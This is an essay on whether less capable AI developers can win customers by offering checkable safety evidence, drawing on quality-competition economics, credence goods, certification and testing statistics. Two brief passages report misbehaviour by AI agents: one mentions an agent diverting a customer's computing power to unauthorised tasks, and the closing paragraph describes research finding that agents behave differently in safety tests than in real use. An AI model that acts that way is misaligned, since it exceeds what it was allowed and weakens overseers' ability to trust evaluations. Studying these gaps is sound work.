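# Can Demonstrable Safety Let Trailing AI Developers Compete Against Capability Leaders?

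## What would competing on safety mean for a trailing AI developer?

Companies that build general-purpose AI models compete mainly on what the models can do. A company whose models can do less has to give customers another reason to buy, often a lower price or convenience. For example, when Amazon (2026) introduced its Ergo model on 1 December 2026, it advertised low cost, high speed and the option to run the model on the customer's own hardware. A developer with a weaker model might also compete on safety, winning over customers, and perhaps regulators and business partners, by showing that its systems are less likely to fail badly.

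Suppose a hospital wants a model that drafts discharge summaries and checks prescriptions against patients' records. One supplier offers the most capable model on the market and a general assurance that it takes safety seriously. A second supplier's model handles fewer of the difficult cases, but the supplier provides results from an outside laboratory's tests on records like the hospital's, a count of the errors that could have hurt a patient, and a log of incidents at other hospitals. It also lets the hospital's staff repeat the tests. The hospital has to decide whether better evidence against a serious failure justifies choosing a less capable model. A bank that wants a model to approve payments faces a similar choice.

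The first supplier is a *capability leader*, a developer whose best available model is among the most capable. The second is a *trailing developer*, whose best model is clearly weaker than the leaders' models at the same date. The date matters because a trailing developer can beat the models that leaders were selling not long before. For example, Ergo scored 65.4 out of 100 on Amazon's own software engineering test, ahead of OpenAI's previous-generation GPT-5.5 at 55.3 but far behind Anthropic's current Claude Opus 5.5 at 85.3.

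The second supplier offers the hospital *assurance*, which means both evidence that a system is safe enough, such as tests, audits, certificates and incident records, and the work of producing that evidence. *Demonstrable safety* is safety that an outsider can check, as opposed to safety that a developer only claims. Assurance doesn't always match actual safety, since a model may be safe for a task on which nobody has tested it, or may fail in a way that extensive testing missed.

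### Private harm and external harm

How much a customer will pay for safety depends on who would suffer from a failure. *Private harm* falls on the customer, as when a bank loses money because its model approved a fraudulent payment. *External harm* falls on people outside the sale and includes catastrophes such as an AI-assisted attack on a country's infrastructure.

A single failure can harm both a company and people outside it. Lightspeed's *AI Safety vs AI Scalability is a False Dichotomy* (2025), an essay by a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, describes the attack on Colonial Pipeline, the operator of the largest pipeline for refined fuel in the United States. After criminals broke into its computers in May 2021, the company shut down the pipeline and paid a ransom of $4.4 million. Filling stations across the Southeast ran dry, and Lightspeed puts the total damage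 in the billions. The ransom and lost business were private harm to Colonial, but the shortage also harmed drivers who had no say in how the company protected its computers.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect on a buyer's choice. A bank expects a serious failure of its AI system to cost it $10 million, and the evidence convinces it that the yearly chance of such a failure is 3% with the leader's model and 1% with the trailing developer's. The difference is worth $200,000 a year to the bank, so at equal prices it should choose the weaker model if the leader's extra capability is worth less than that. Suppose the bank's choice also changes, by one in a million, the probability of a catastrophe that would cost the world $1 trillion. The expected damage at stake is $1 million, five times the bank's private benefit, but the bank's own share is only $10 if it would bear one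 part in 100,000 of the world's losses.

Economists describe factories' greenhouse gas emissions in the same way. The polluter bears a tiny share of the damage and so spends too little on preventing it. A bank whose directors care about humanity may well pay more than $10, but they would still have to ask whether buying a weaker model is a sensible way to spend the money. A developer can also reduce catastrophic risk by publishing its safety methods for every rival to use, and a purely altruistic customer ought to value that at least as highly as the same methods inside one supplier's product. Yet publishing them gives away the safety lead that the developer hoped to sell.

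Harm to customers and harm to outsiders sometimes overlap, which helps the strategy somewhat. An AI agent that diverts a customer's computing power to unauthorised tasks adds to the customer's bill, and the same behaviour in a far more capable system could be dangerous to everyone. A customer who pays to avoid it for selfish reasons therefore buys some protection for outsiders too. Liability law can also turn external harm into private harm. If a patient receives a wrong dose, the hospital may have to pay compensation, so it has a reason to prevent such errors even though the patient is not party to its contract with the AI supplier. Liability works poorly for the largest catastrophes, because no customer could pay for the damage.

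### How far behind are the trailing developers?

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models from many developers, combines nine sets of tests into a single score, the Intelligence Index. Office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning each make up a quarter of it. Only 5% of the score depends on avoiding false answers, so the index measures almost entirely capability.

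| Model | Developer | Score | Month (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 | November |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 62 | November |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 | November |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 46 | October |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 44 | November |
| Muse Ember | Meta | 36 | November |

The top score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, which ranks the model first of 74 and gives a median of 40 for comparable models. The scores for OpenAI and Google come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Meta is the clearest case of a large company that trails despite having ample money and engineers. Its Muse Wonder scores 44, which is 21 points below Fable 5.2 but above the median.

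A trailing developer selling safety would also have to compete with very cheap models, such as Meta's smaller model, Muse Ember. According to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), Muse Ember costs 14 cents per task on the index and Muse Wonder costs $6.95. Fable 5.2 costs $26.54, about 190 times as much as Ember. A trailing developer that spends heavily on assurance has to persuade customers who can accept a weaker model to pay extra for that assurance, and persuade other customers to give up the leaders' capability.

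The gap looks smaller when measured in time. The best figures concern open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. For each model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available proprietary model had first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagships had started out between two and six months behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the usual lag at about four months in September, with the gap reopening at each round of releases. These figures measure the lag behind what the leaders sell, and Raschka points out that the leaders may have had equally strong models in private for longer.

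A three-month lag is partly encouraging for the strategy. A bank or hospital that would have been content with the leaders' models in early September can now get similar general capability from a trailing developer, and it may reasonably care more about avoiding a bad failure than about the last three months of progress. However, its competitors may already be using the leaders' newer models to do things that the trailing developer's model cannot.

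The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. When Artificial Analysis moved to a harder version of its index in October, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12, with much of the difference in science and expert-level questions. Kimi K3.1 Pro still came first on one of the nine tests, which measures work in a computer terminal, and Meta's Muse Wonder Full came first on another, in knowledge work. The order at the top is also unsettled. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. Before Fable 5.2 came out, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported scores of 166, 164 and 162 for the top three models on the index of the research group Epoch AI. It therefore makes sense to speak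 of a small group of leaders. The hospital, however, cares about the gap on its own task, which could be far smaller than 21 points, or zero.

### Two opening positions

Lightspeed's essay argues that safety will speed up AI sales to large organisations. A finance director will not let an AI system close the accounts if it might falsify them, and a compliance officer has to be able to explain an automated decision to the regulator. The essay's precedent is Rubrik, a data-backup company in which Lightspeed also invested. Rubrik built ransomware protection into its product while established rivals treated it as an afterthought, and its revenue passed $1 billion.

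The essay is an investor's case for its own holdings. It credits trust for the fast growth of Anthropic's programming tool without separating the effect of trust from how well the tool works. Its claim is also narrower than its title might suggest, since it concerns "markets requiring frontier-level AI capabilities". The essay's line "Capabilities get you in the room. Reliability will get you the contract" describes the difficulty for a trailing developer, which has no chance to show its evidence of safety if its model is too weak for buyers to consider. Anthropic, which Lightspeed offers as proof of the thesis, now has the top model on the Intelligence Index, so its success cannot settle whether safety makes up for weaker capability.

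The claim that safety wins customers often comes with a larger one, that rivals will then have to match the safer developer and competition will improve safeguards across the industry. Anthropic has called this a "race to the top" since September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy and committed to stricter precautions for more capable models. Such a race would suit a developer that mainly wants a safer industry better than a trailing developer that wants to stay in business, because a rival that copies the trailing developer's safeguards takes away its selling point and still has the better model.

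The opposing view is that spending on safety puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage. Researchers' time and computing power that go into safety are not available for making the model more capable. Long testing delays a release, and strict safeguards make a model refuse some harmless requests. These losses of usefulness, speed and money are the *safety tax*. If customers cannot see what they are getting in return, they will buy from a rival that avoided these losses, and that rival can put the proceeds into its next model. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) gave an early formal version of this argument by modeling teams that skimp on precautions to finish first. A trailing developer would seem least able to bear the tax, since it has less capability to give up.

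Neither camp relies on the market alone. In *Dreamforce 2026 showed AI safety is the new big tech battleground*, Kelly (2026) reported a September conversation between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the head of the software company Salesforce. Amodei wanted the AI industry to invest more in safety and then to ask "what can we do to set standards for everyone?" A few days earlier, he had published an essay calling for slower development across the industry. Lightspeed also wants a uniform set of basic safety principles. If safety reliably paid for itself, there would be less need to ask everyone else to adopt it. The call for common rules is easiest to understand for external harm, because customers have little reason to pay to prevent it. Demand for protection from private harm may still be enough to support a business.

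### What has to be true for the strategy to work

Four conditions have to hold together, for the same product and the same customers.

1. Buyers value safety. They must care enough about avoiding a failure to accept a weaker model, a higher price than the cheapest models carry, or both. Private harm gives them a direct motive. For external harm, someone else usually has to supply one, for instance a regulator or an insurer.

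2. Buyers can check it. If the hospital cannot tell good evidence from a confident brochure, the capability leader can match the trailing developer's claims at almost no cost. The checking also has to be cheap enough that an ordinary customer will do it or trust somebody who has.

3. The trailing developer really is safer. This is harder to establish than it looks, because a model can make fewer mistakes simply by attempting less. When tested on factual questions, Muse Ember had what Artificial Analysis calls a hallucination rate of 17.4%, a measure of how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%. But Ember declined to answer 64% of the questions and got only 21.1% right. For a hospital that can pass the unanswered questions to a doctor, this may be a good bargain. For one that bought the model because it is short of doctors, it is not.

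4. The lead lasts. The developer needs time to gather its evidence, get through the customer's purchasing process and earn back what it spent before a capability leader offers something equally safe. Test results apply to a particular version of a model, and versions change quickly: Claude Opus 5.5 led the Intelligence Index in late October 2026, and by mid-November three other models had passed it.

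## Do economic models of quality competition leave room for a safer second firm?

Whether a lead in safety lasts depends on what rivals do. A capability leader that loses customers to a safer developer can cut its price or improve its own safety. Economists have modeled this kind of competition since the late 1970s. They usually start from *vertical differentiation*, in which every buyer would pick the same product if prices were equal, but some would pay much more than others for it.

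### One scale of quality

*Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (Shaked and Sutton, 1982) models firms that decide whether to enter a market, then choose the quality of their product, and finally set a price. Price comes last because a firm can change it at will, while a new design takes time. Buyers have the same tastes but different incomes, so richer buyers are willing to pay more for the same improvement. The model assumes that production costs nothing and that any firm can choose the best possible quality.

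With exactly two firms in the market, one chooses the top quality and the other deliberately chooses a lower one. If their products were identical, they would undercut each other until the price reached zero. By choosing different qualities, both make a profit, though the firm with the higher quality makes more.

A simpler version of the model gives exact numbers. Let the leader's quality be 1 and the trailing firm's quality be k, a fraction between 0 and 1. Buyers' taste for quality, t, is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A buyer values the leader's product at t and the trailing firm's at kt. If the leader charges P and the trailing firm charges p, buyers with t above (P − p)/(1 − k) choose the leader. Those with t between p/k and that threshold choose the trailing firm, and the rest buy nothing.

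Each firm sets its most profitable price given the other's price. For the leader that price is P = (1 − k + p)/2, and for the trailing firm it is p = kP/2. Solving the two equations gives the trailing firm's profit as k(1 − k)/(4 − k)², which rises until the firm's quality reaches 4/7 of the leader's (k = 4/7) and then falls. Choi and Shin (1992) published this result in *A Comment on a Model of Vertical Product Differentiation* and showed that, at that quality, the trailing firm charges 2/7 of the leader's price.

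At that point the leader charges 1/4 and sells to 7/12 of the buyers. The trailing firm charges 1/14 and sells to 7/24 of them, and one buyer in eight buys nothing. Price times sales gives the leader a profit of 7/48 and the trailing firm 1/48, a ratio of seven to one. The trailing firm earns little, but it would earn even less by catching up. If it raised its quality to 0.9, stronger price competition would cut its profit by 55% and the leader's by 71%.

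The trailing firm survives because its product differs from the leader's. Shaked and Sutton also proved that both firms earn more when the better product improves, since a wider quality gap weakens price competition. In a model of this kind, a trailing developer would benefit when the leader releases a more capable system.

In these models, the trailing firm serves the customers who care least about quality, which is a problem for the safety strategy. If safety is simply one ingredient of quality, the buyers who care most about it go to the leader, and the trailing firm competes on low prices. That describes Meta's cheap Muse Ember well, but not a developer that charges extra for assurance.

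### Safety as a second scale

A developer that competes on safety needs buyers to value safety as well as capability, and it needs to lead on safety. *Product and Price Competition in a Two-Dimensional Vertical Differentiation Model* (Vandenbosch and Weinberg, 1995) models two firms that each choose a level for two qualities and then set prices. When the range of possible levels is equally wide for both qualities, the firms tend to differ as much as possible on one and match on the other. One large difference is enough to prevent a price war, and a firm that also fell behind on the other quality would lose sales.

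*Product Positioning in a Two-Dimensional Vertical Differentiation Model* (Lauga and Ofek, 2011) adds production costs that rise with quality. As long as quality is not too expensive, the firms offer different levels of whichever quality has the wider range between its worst and best available levels. On the other quality, both firms offer the best level if quality is cheap to produce and the lowest if it is moderately expensive. At still higher costs, the firms can differ on both qualities, with one firm best at both and its rival worst at both.

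A trailing developer needs an outcome in which the leader has the more capable model and the trailing developer has the safer one, and none of these outcomes fits. If capability has the wider range, the developers differ in capability but match on safety, both choosing the highest level if safety is cheap and the lowest if it is moderately expensive. Customers may be well protected when safety is cheap, but the trailing developer has no safety advantage to sell them. If safety has the wider range, one developer is safer, but both have equally capable models. This describes competition among capability leaders, which excludes a developer that cannot build a leading model.

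Some of what developers call safety is a matter of taste, so it can't be ranked from worse to better. A company that tutors children wants a model that refuses anything doubtful, while a security researcher finds the same refusals useless. *The Max-Min-Min Principle of Product Differentiation* (Ansari, Economides and Steckel, 1996) models products with attributes of this sort, where each buyer has an ideal point and dislikes products that are far from it. Two firms again differ on only one attribute, even when there are three, and both choose the middle position on the rest.

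Firms normally differ on the attribute buyers care about most. With two attributes, they can differ on either one as long as neither matters more than about two and a half times as much as the other. In Ansari and colleagues' example of chocolate ice cream, the fat content of brands ranges from nothing to about 22 grams per 100 grams, while nearly all have around 25 grams of sugar. A strict AI developer and a permissive one can coexist if customers care intensely about how strict a model is, but both will settle on moderate strictness if customers care much more about something else.

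### When each firm can lead on one quality

Barigozzi and Ma (2018), in *Product differentiation with multiple qualities*, showed that the matching result depends on the simplifying assumptions that buyers' tastes are spread evenly across a range and that the cost of one quality does not depend on the level of the other. They allowed any number of qualities and more general patterns of taste and cost, and examined what leads two firms to choose similar or different qualities.

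Both firms design for the same undecided buyers, those who find the two products equally attractive, and this pulls the firms towards the same qualities. Each firm also considers how its qualities will affect the price its rival sets afterwards, because a higher rival price lets it charge more itself. The firms can choose different levels of a quality if they differ in how strongly it affects the rival's price or in how much it costs them to raise it.

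Barigozzi and Ma work through an example of a product with two qualities, where improving one changes the cost of improving the other. They do not write about AI, but the two qualities can stand for capability and safety. The example uses arbitrary units.

| Effect of more capability on the cost of safety | Firm A: capability, safety | Firm B: capability, safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75, 1.5 | 2.25, 1.5 |
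| Makes safety costlier | 0.4, 1.4 | 2, 1 |
| Makes safety cheaper | 2, 2.5 | 4, 3.5 |

When capability has no effect on the cost of safety, the firms match on safety, as in the older models. When capability makes safety costlier, Firm B leads on capability and Firm A leads on safety, as the strategy requires. When capability makes safety cheaper, Firm B leads on both. The figures satisfy the conditions that any stable outcome must meet, but Barigozzi and Ma did not check in every case whether either firm could gain by changing its position.

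In the middle row, a safety tax that grows with capability burdens any careful developer, but it also keeps the leader from matching a careful rival's safety. A trailing developer therefore benefits when making a very capable model safe is expensive. It would lose this advantage if the leader could use its more capable models to find and fix their own faults cheaply, because the leader would then be ahead on both capability and safety.

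In all three rows, their formulas also give the two firms equal market shares and equal profits. The simpler model's seven-to-one gap depends on its assumption that quality is free. When quality raises the cost of each unit, the weaker firm's product is cheaper to make, which makes up for its lower price.

However, much of the cost of assurance does not rise with sales. An outside laboratory charges roughly the same to test a model whether it has a thousand customers or a million. Barigozzi and Ma leave out such fixed costs, which favour the larger seller because it can spread them over more sales. The two firms in their model also start with the same technology and choose their positions freely, whereas a trailing developer does not choose to be behind on capability.

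Their everyday example is cars. BMW has the better reputation for performance and Lexus for comfort, but any car from either company beats a Yugo, a notoriously poor Yugoslav make, on both. Similarly, a trailing AI developer can hope to compete on safety, as Lexus does on comfort, only if its model is good enough for buyers to consider.

AI developers may also specialise because they are good at different things. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, modelled any number of developers that divide their investment among several capabilities, such as mathematics and coding, to beat one another in head-to-head comparisons. Developers with similar production methods tend to build similar models. In one of their examples, one developer gets four times as much as its rival from investing in one capability, the rival has the same advantage in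 a second capability, and each invests only where it has the advantage.

Raman and colleagues then looked at data from LM Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, and OpenRouter, a service that offers many developers' models through one connection. Developers improved most in the categories where they lagged but kept their strengths, and customers spread their use over more developers. This is encouraging for the idea that a market can support models with different strengths. But the examples concern competition on capabilities, and the model leaves out prices. A trailing developer would have to show that it has a similarly lasting advantage in safety, and a leader that works hardest on its weaknesses may well work on safety too.

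### A buyer's break-even

The economic models above describe what firms choose in the long run. A customer choosing between two AI models this year has to take their strengths as given and decide whether the difference in safety is worth the difference in capability. In an invented example, the leader's model completes 90% of a company's tasks and the trailing developer's completes 80%. Each completed task is worth $100. Serious failures occur in 4 tasks per 1,000 with the leader's model and 1 per 1,000 with the trailing developer's.

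Over 1,000 tasks, the leader's model completes 100 more than the safer model, which adds $10,000 in value, but it also causes three more serious failures. At equal prices, the company should choose the safer model only if those three failures would cost it more than $10,000, or about $3,333 each. A failure costs far less than that for a marketing department whose worst outcome is an embarrassing draft, and far more for a hospital that pays for the consequences of a wrong dose.

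To find the break-even cost of a failure, a buyer adds the value of the extra tasks the more capable model completes to any extra price of the safer model, then divides the sum by the number of failures avoided. Here, each $1 cut in the trailing developer's price per task lowers the break-even cost by $333, and each $1 cut in the leader's price raises it by the same amount.

| Situation | Loss per failure above which the safer model wins |
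|---|---|
| Equal prices | $3,333 |
| Trailing developer charges $5 less per task | $1,667 |
| Leader charges $5 less per task | $5,000 |
| Leader halves its failures to 2 per 1,000, equal prices | $10,000 |
| Staff finish uncompleted tasks for $40 each, equal prices | $1,333 |

A discount of $10 a task would win the trailing developer every customer, if it could afford to offer one. The leader's most effective response is to improve its own safety. Halving its failure rate triples the line, and matching the trailing developer's rate removes it, since no buyer then has a reason to choose the weaker model at the same price. If neither model changes, the trailing developer benefits most from having customers whose staff can take over when the model stops before finishing a task, so that an uncompleted task costs them $40 of labour instead of the full $100 (last row).

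Prices will not stay equal. Suppose that buyers' losses per failure are spread evenly from zero to $10,000, that each buyer has the same number of tasks, and that running the models costs nothing. The trailing developer's best price is then the average of $20 and the leader's price, and the leader's best price is the average of $10 and the trailing developer's price. Both conditions are met when the leader charges $13.33 per task and the trailing developer charges $16.67. The less capable model costs more but still wins every buyer who would lose more than $4,444 per failure, which is 56% of the market. Averaged over all tasks in the market, the trailing developer earns $9.26 per task and the leader earns $5.93.

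When buyers have less to lose, the trailing developer also has to compete on price. If losses run only up to $5,000, it charges $6.67 against the leader's $8.33 and keeps 44% of the buyers. It loses its last customer only when the largest loss in the market falls to $1,667, half the loss at which a buyer would be indifferent between the two products at equal prices.

So the strategy can work quite well while the leader's safety stays where it is, but the leader may have reason to improve it. If the leader could match the trailing developer's failure rate at no cost in the market with losses up to $10,000, its model would be worth $10 more per task than the trailing developer's to every buyer. It could then charge just under $10 and take the whole market, earning almost $10 a task instead of $5.93 and leaving the trailing developer with no revenue.

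Two things could keep the leader from matching the safer developer. The first is the safety tax. If matching lowered the leader's completion rate by more than about four percentage points, it would earn more by leaving the cautious customers to its rival. The second is a very wide spread in how much customers could lose. If losses ran up to $25,000, the leader would earn $10.70 a task by serving only the less cautious customers at a good price, so it would not match the safer developer even if matching were free. By Shaked and Sutton's reasoning, the difference between the products protects both firms from a price war. But the margin is thin, and a trailing developer would be unwise to build a business on it.

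The break-even calculation assumes that failures rise in proportion to use. Tsoy (2026) makes the same assumption in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. In that paper's model, one AI developer supplies several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. The agencies bear the cost when the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. Extra safety training makes such accidents rarer, which lowers the agencies' costs and raises the fee they will pay. The developer therefore has a reason to invest in safety even if accidents don't harm its own reputation.

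But the developer bargains with each agency over the fee and collects only part of the benefit. Tsoy finds that the developer may therefore invest less in safety than would be best for the industry. In the example above, a buyer who loses $10,000 per failure would pay up to $20 more per task for the safer model. If the two split that gain evenly, the trailing developer would get $10 per task. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that safety training never makes a model less useful, so Tsoy's analysis does not cover how a buyer would trade safety against capability.

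### More rivals, linked tastes and split purchases

Nearly all these models have two firms, whereas the AI market has several leaders with similar scores. In Shaked and Sutton's model, if three or more firms enter, they all choose the top quality and prices fall to zero, so only two enter. This limit depends on the assumption that the richest buyer has between two and four times the income of the poorest. Their proof implies that a third firm needs a ratio above four and a fourth firm a ratio above eight. A good AI model is probably worth far more than eight times as much to a bank as to a student, so there is likely room for several levels of quality.

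Competition among equally capable leaders still hurts the safer developer. In the example with losses up to $10,000, suppose several leaders offer the same model and push its price down to its running cost of zero. The trailing developer's best price falls from $16.67 to $10, its share from 56% to 33%, and its earnings from $9.26 to $3.33 per task in the market. Competition from a second trailing developer with an equally good safety record would eliminate those remaining earnings.

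When several leaders have near-identical products, each also has more reason to compete with the safer developer on safety. A leader that shares the market with only one safer rival gives up $5.93 a task when it changes its product. But a leader competing with near-identical rivals earns nothing, so it gains from matching the safer developer's failure rate as long as it can still complete more than 80% of tasks. Raman and colleagues found that the frontier is becoming more crowded.

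Most of these models also assume that buyers see quality perfectly. If a buyer believes only half of the claimed difference in failure rates, the break-even doubles to $6,667. How far buyers can check such claims is a separate problem.

Models with two qualities usually assume that a buyer's taste for one is unrelated to their taste for the other. Barigozzi and Ma also assume this and leave linked tastes to future research, but a link could strongly affect which customers a safer developer can win. In the break-even example, a buyer prefers the safer model when a failure costs more than about 33 times the value of a completed task. A company with $100 tasks and $5,000 failures would therefore prefer the safer model. A company with the same failure costs but $200 tasks would prefer the leader's, because the extra capability is worth twice as much to it. If the organisations with the most to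 lose also have the hardest and most valuable work, as an investment bank might, the leader can win the customers the trailing developer built its product for. The trailing developer's best prospects are customers with routine work and expensive mistakes, such as a pharmacy that checks repeat prescriptions.

Finally, the models make each buyer choose one supplier, while a company can use several AI models and send each task to the one that suits it. Suppose a failure costs a company $500 in nine tasks out of ten and $20,000 in the tenth. Its average loss per failure is $2,450, below the $3,333 line, so with a single supplier it would choose the leader. If it can split its work, it should send the $20,000 tasks to the trailing developer, and it would pay up to $50 more per task to do so. The trailing developer would then get a tenth of the company's work instead of none.

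The same freedom hurts the safer firm in other cases. A cautious company that would have bought only the safer model can now give the leader all its low-stakes tasks. It can also buy the leader's model and add its own safety checks. For a company that loses $6,000 per failure, the safer model is worth $74 a task after expected losses and the leader's is worth $66. If extra checks at $2 a task halved the leader's failures, the leader's model would be worth $76, and the company would choose it over the safer one.

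## Can buyers tell which AI developer is safer?

In all these calculations, the buyer knows how often each model fails. A real buyer has only a sales presentation, some published test results and perhaps a few months of experience with the product. A developer that cannot prove its safety with evidence of this kind will struggle to charge for it.

### Why hidden safety earns no premium

George Akerlof explained the problem with second-hand cars in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Sellers know whether their cars are sound and buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of the best cars then refuse to sell, which lowers the average quality of the cars on offer and pushes the price down again, in the worst case until nobody trades.

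The same can happen to AI safety. Suppose a buyer loses $10,000 per serious failure. A model that fails in 1 task per 1,000 is then worth $30 more per task to that buyer than an equally capable model that fails in 4. Suppose also that half of all developers have reached the lower rate, at a cost of $20 per task, but outsiders can't tell which half. The buyer will pay only $15 extra per task for any of the models. The careful developers lose $5 on every task, so they drop their precautions, and buyers who realise this stop paying extra at all. Everyone loses, because the precautions were worth $30 per task and cost only $20.

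Buyers can judge many products by using them. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Michael Darby and Edi Karni pointed out that some qualities stay hidden even after use. A patient whose appendix has been taken out feels the same whether or not it was diseased, and has to take the surgeon's word that the operation was necessary. Economists call a product like this a *credence good*.

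AI safety is a credence good largely because serious failures are rare. If a hospital runs 500 prescriptions through each of the two models, it should expect an average of two serious failures from the leader's model and 0.5 from the safer one. The safer model has a 27% chance of doing no better than the leader's in that trial. The hospital may also miss some failures, because a bad reaction to a wrong dose can look like a worsening illness.

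Buyers can learn more from experience about small, frequent errors than about rare, severe ones. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) lists buyers' ignorance of product risks among the factors that distort how much care companies take. But he expects market forces to work better for product accidents and small risks than for catastrophes that harm third parties.

### Disclosure, reputation and certificates

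One remedy is for the safer developer to publish its results. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981 that this can force every seller to do the same. Suppose four developers have failure rates of 1, 2, 3 and 4 per 1,000, and each can prove its own rate. If none publishes, buyers assume the average, 2.5. The safest developer gains by publishing, and buyers then assume the other three average 3. The developer with a rate of 2 now gains by publishing too, and then so does the one with a rate of 3. Buyers can then infer that the last developer's rate is 4, even if it publishes nothing.

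For disclosure to show buyers which developer is safer, developers have to know their own failure rates and be able to prove them cheaply. Buyers have to be able to catch a lie and treat silence as bad news. These conditions don't appear to hold in the AI market. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their models and practices. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41. Several of the questions were harder than the year before, which may explain part of the fall, but companies were also less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's summary of the same work, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier.

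A developer can also ask buyers to trust it because it has a lot to lose. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, argued that a company will keep its promises if customers pay it a premium that it would lose by cheating. In a simple version, a developer could save s dollars a year by secretly cutting its safety work, while its reputation earns it m dollars a year. Customers discover cheating with probability q in any year, and the interest rate is r. A year of cheating saves the developer s but carries a probability q of losing future income worth m/r, so honesty pays if m is at least rs/q.

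If the saving is $1 million and the interest rate is 10%, a premium of $100,000 a year is enough when customers always find out within the year. If they have only a 5% chance of finding out each year, the premium has to be $2 million a year. Reputation is therefore an expensive guarantee when failures are rare. The premium has to be even higher if the developer expects to lose its advantage. A 50% chance each year that a rival will make its reputation worthless has the same effect as raising the interest rate from 10% to 120%, which increases the required premium from $2 million to $24 million a year.

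Carl Shapiro argued in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983) that a company must first earn its reputation by selling a good product at the price of a poor one until customers learn the difference. It recovers this early loss by charging a premium later. A trailing AI developer would have to finance this period while competing with rivals that are already well known. A capability leader also has more sales to lose from a scandal, so a buyer may reasonably trust its promises more.

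The remaining possibility is an outside certifier. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a single certifier that can find out a product's true quality, chooses how much to reveal, and charges the seller. Suppose products' values to buyers are spread evenly between $0 and $100. The certifier can charge $50 and give the same certificate to everyone who pays. Buyers then value a certified product at the average, $50, and assume that an uncertified one is worthless, so every seller buys a certificate. The certifier collects the whole value of the market, and buyers learn nothing about which products are better.

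Competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal more. Real certifiers also worry about their reputations, so a certificate that gives buyers no information is an extreme case. But buyers should still ask who paid for a certificate and how many applicants failed.

### How much testing would prove a difference?

Even an honest certifier needs many tests to show that a model rarely fails. If a model fails with probability p on each task, its chance of completing n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. A certifier who sees no failures in n tasks can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 1,000 tasks, that limit is about 3 failures per 1,000.

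A developer's model has to be much safer than a standard to be likely to pass this kind of test. Showing a failure rate below 1 per 1,000 takes 3,000 tasks without a failure, and a model whose true rate is exactly 1 per 1,000 has only a 5% chance of achieving that. Showing that the same model is safer than the leader's, which fails 4 times per 1,000, takes 750 tasks without a failure, and its chance of achieving that is slightly less than half.

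Comparing two developers whose rates are both unknown takes more tasks. The table gives the number of tasks each developer needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of finding one if the models are equally safe.

| True failure rates | Tasks needed per developer |
|---|---|
| 4 and 1 per 1,000 | 4,300 |
| 4 and 2 per 1,000 | 11,700 |
| 4 and 3 per 1,000 | 54,700 |
| 4 and 1 per 10,000 | 43,600 |
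| 4 and 1 per million | 4,360,000 |

These figures assume that failures are independent. If one flaw makes a model fail on many similar prescriptions, the tester needs more data. Rarer failures take more testing to measure, so the worst failures are the hardest to compare.

Driverless cars have the same problem. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than human drivers. To have an 80% chance of showing that it was 20% better, it would need about 11 billion miles, which would take a hundred cars 500 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so comparing injury rates takes far fewer miles. Waymo relies on these more common events when it compares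 its crashes with those of human drivers.

A small developer collects this evidence slowly. Suppose customers run 100,000 tasks a day with checked results on a leader's model and 2,000 on a trailing developer's. For failures that occur a few times per million tasks, each developer needs 4.36 million checked results. The leader collects them in about six weeks. The trailing developer takes six years, and it will have replaced its model many times by then. It can use data from older versions only if it can show that the new version is at least as safe.

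Laboratory tests are faster because they can concentrate on difficult cases, where failures are common. They can also be cheap. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks and 192 models for Britain's AI Security Institute. On several of the benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's full score, at 1% to 3% of the usual cost. But a benchmark score is a good guide to failures in a hospital only if the model behaves the same way there as it does in the test.

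AI agents often behave differently in safety tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared OpenAI's safety tests of AI agents with similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

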